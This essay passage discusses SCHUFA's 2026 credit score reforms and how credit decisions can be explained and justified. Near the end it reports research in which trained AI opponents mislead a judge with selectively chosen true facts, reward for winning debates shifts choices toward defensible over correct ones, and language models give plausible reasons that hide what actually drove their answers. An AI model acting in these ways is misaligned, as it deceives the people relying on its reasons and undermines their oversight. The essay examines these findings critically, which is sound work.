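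The published points include these:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100, for a default that the person has just settled | 264, for no default |
| Enquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0, for three or more | 117, for none |
| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0, for four or more | 99, for none or one |

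Huertas's legal briefing, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, adds that a settled default earns 135 points after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score for someone with an unsettled default.

Suppose a man settled a default a year ago and has since asked three banks about credit cards, a few months apart. Compared with someone with full marks, he loses 129 points for the default and 117 for the enquiries. These numbers are exact attributions because the score is the sum of the points for each criterion. If the default was somebody else's, he could also see that deleting it would add 129 points.

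Publishing a rule also makes it easier to criticise and defend. According to Huertas, the old system counted an enquiry and the contract that followed it separately, so a careful customer could lose points by comparing offers. SCHUFA now treats them as one event and counts repeated enquiries within 28 days only once. This change addresses an objection about what should count, and people can raise such objections much more easily when they know how the score works.

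Advisers at Germany's consumer centres recorded other complaints about the score between March and May 2026, and vzbv analysed them in June. One man had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, but scored only 695. Others lost points for moving home or switching to a cheaper bank, and one asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risks.

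These people could look up the criteria, but wanted to know why the criteria were fair or relevant. Their complaints show that customers can receive a nearly complete explanation and still ask for a justification, but not how common such problems are, because the advisers selected striking cases. vzbv also wants assurance that the data and models are valid, and ways to take account of hardship. These demands correspond to several rows of the bank's table.

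Some of the objections may have good answers. For instance, SCHUFA could publish figures showing that people who have recently moved default more often. That would establish that the criterion is relevant, but people could still argue about whether a job-related move should count against anyone. The man with 300,000 euros has a different complaint, since the score apparently gives no credit for savings. Only a lender that looked beyond the score could take his savings into account.

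The new score still has some of the old problems. According to Biallo (2026), a consumer finance guide, SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria. But the score rewards holding the same credit card for many years, which a young adult cannot have done. The criteria are public, though, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing such a proxy for age.

A bank may also refuse someone over a score that is not in her SCHUFA account. By March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to the new score, and Huertas reports that the old ones will remain available until the end of 2028. Even a lender that uses the new score sets its own cut-off, which SCHUFA's table of points does not include.

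The evidence on accuracy is limited. SCHUFA says that its corporate customers' tests confirmed the new score's high predictive accuracy. It also says that 83 per cent of people stayed in the same score class, while 9 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down, but agreement between the two scores doesn't show that either is accurate. Huertas advises lenders to check for themselves whether twelve criteria are enough. If lenders add complex models of their own to make up for lost detail, customers will again face a decision they can't work out by hand.

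### Can machines write the justification?

Górski thinks language models could in principle turn the facts of a credit case and the output of an explanation program into a convincing justification. Because such models can generate falsehoods presented as facts, he is working on adding a layer of logical rules that encode what experts know about the scoring system.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, favour programs that construct and weigh arguments. A legal precedent can be represented as three rules. Two favour opposite sides and can be defeated by exceptions, and the third settles which of those two prevails. In the loan case, one rule might be that heavy card use counts against lending, another that four years of prompt payment counts in favour, and the third that card use takes priority. The applicant could challenge any of the three,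 for example by arguing that prompt payment should take priority when the loan is small.

This format is much closer to legal reasoning than a list of numbers. If the program makes the decision by applying the three rules, its justification describes what it did. If a neural network makes the decision and another program constructs the rules afterwards, the argument may again fail to describe how the network reached its decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that researchers still need to test the approach in real courts.

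An experiment in medicine suggests how well machines can learn to argue, and why that may be worrying. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) used records of 18,585 hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each case, a neural network standing in for a human judge saw only six of the 44 facts about the patient and picked the better of two treatments. The treatment the clinician had actually given counted as the right answer.

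With six facts chosen at random, the judge was right 65 per cent of the time. With the six facts that SHAP ranked highest, it was right about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained programs to argue by taking turns presenting facts for rival treatments. When these programs chose six facts to support the clinician's treatment, the judge's accuracy rose to nearly 90 per cent.

SHAP's poor result fits the distinction between explaining a decision and supporting it, since the facts that most influenced a program need not be the ones that best persuade a judge. But the comparison favours the debaters, because the researchers had trained them, but not SHAP, to persuade this particular judge. In the 90 per cent test, the debaters also knew which treatment they were to defend, so the figure measures their ability to argue for a given answer, not to find the right one.

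Sukovic and Radanovic then trained opponents to mislead the judge. When an opponent faced a program that had learned to choose evidence without debating anyone, it supplied three of the six facts and cut the judge's accuracy in choosing treatments to 38 per cent, even though all six facts were true. When the program had been trained by debate, accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent. An applicant who receives only the bank's side of the argument lacks this protection, and would need an adviser, human or machine, who could select facts in her favour.

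The researchers also trained the treatment-choosing program with a reward for choices that won debates. The judge then preferred its choices, but the program's estimated performance fell somewhat when the reward for winning was large. A bank that trained its model this way might start to favour refusals that are easy to defend over ones that are right.

The reasons a language model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and defended their choices with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but a bank could run the same kind of test on a current one by varying an applicant's file and checking whether the decisions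 change as the written reasons imply.

It would be safer if the language model only drafted the letter and had no part in the decision. The bank could then check each statement in the draft against the scoring model. For example, if the draft gave card use as the main reason, the bank could recalculate the score with a lower card balance. Attributions would also help the bank check whether the letter had left out a large influence on the score.

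Software cannot similarly check the part of the letter that defends the bank's values. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate this part, since facts do not determine which ethical principle should come first. A program might learn what most people believe is right, but most people can be wrong, as supporters of slavery were. A language model could still draft an argument for the 90 per cent cut-off, or suggest objections the bank had missed. But someone at the bank would have to decide whether the argument was good enough to act on, and take responsibility if it wasn't.
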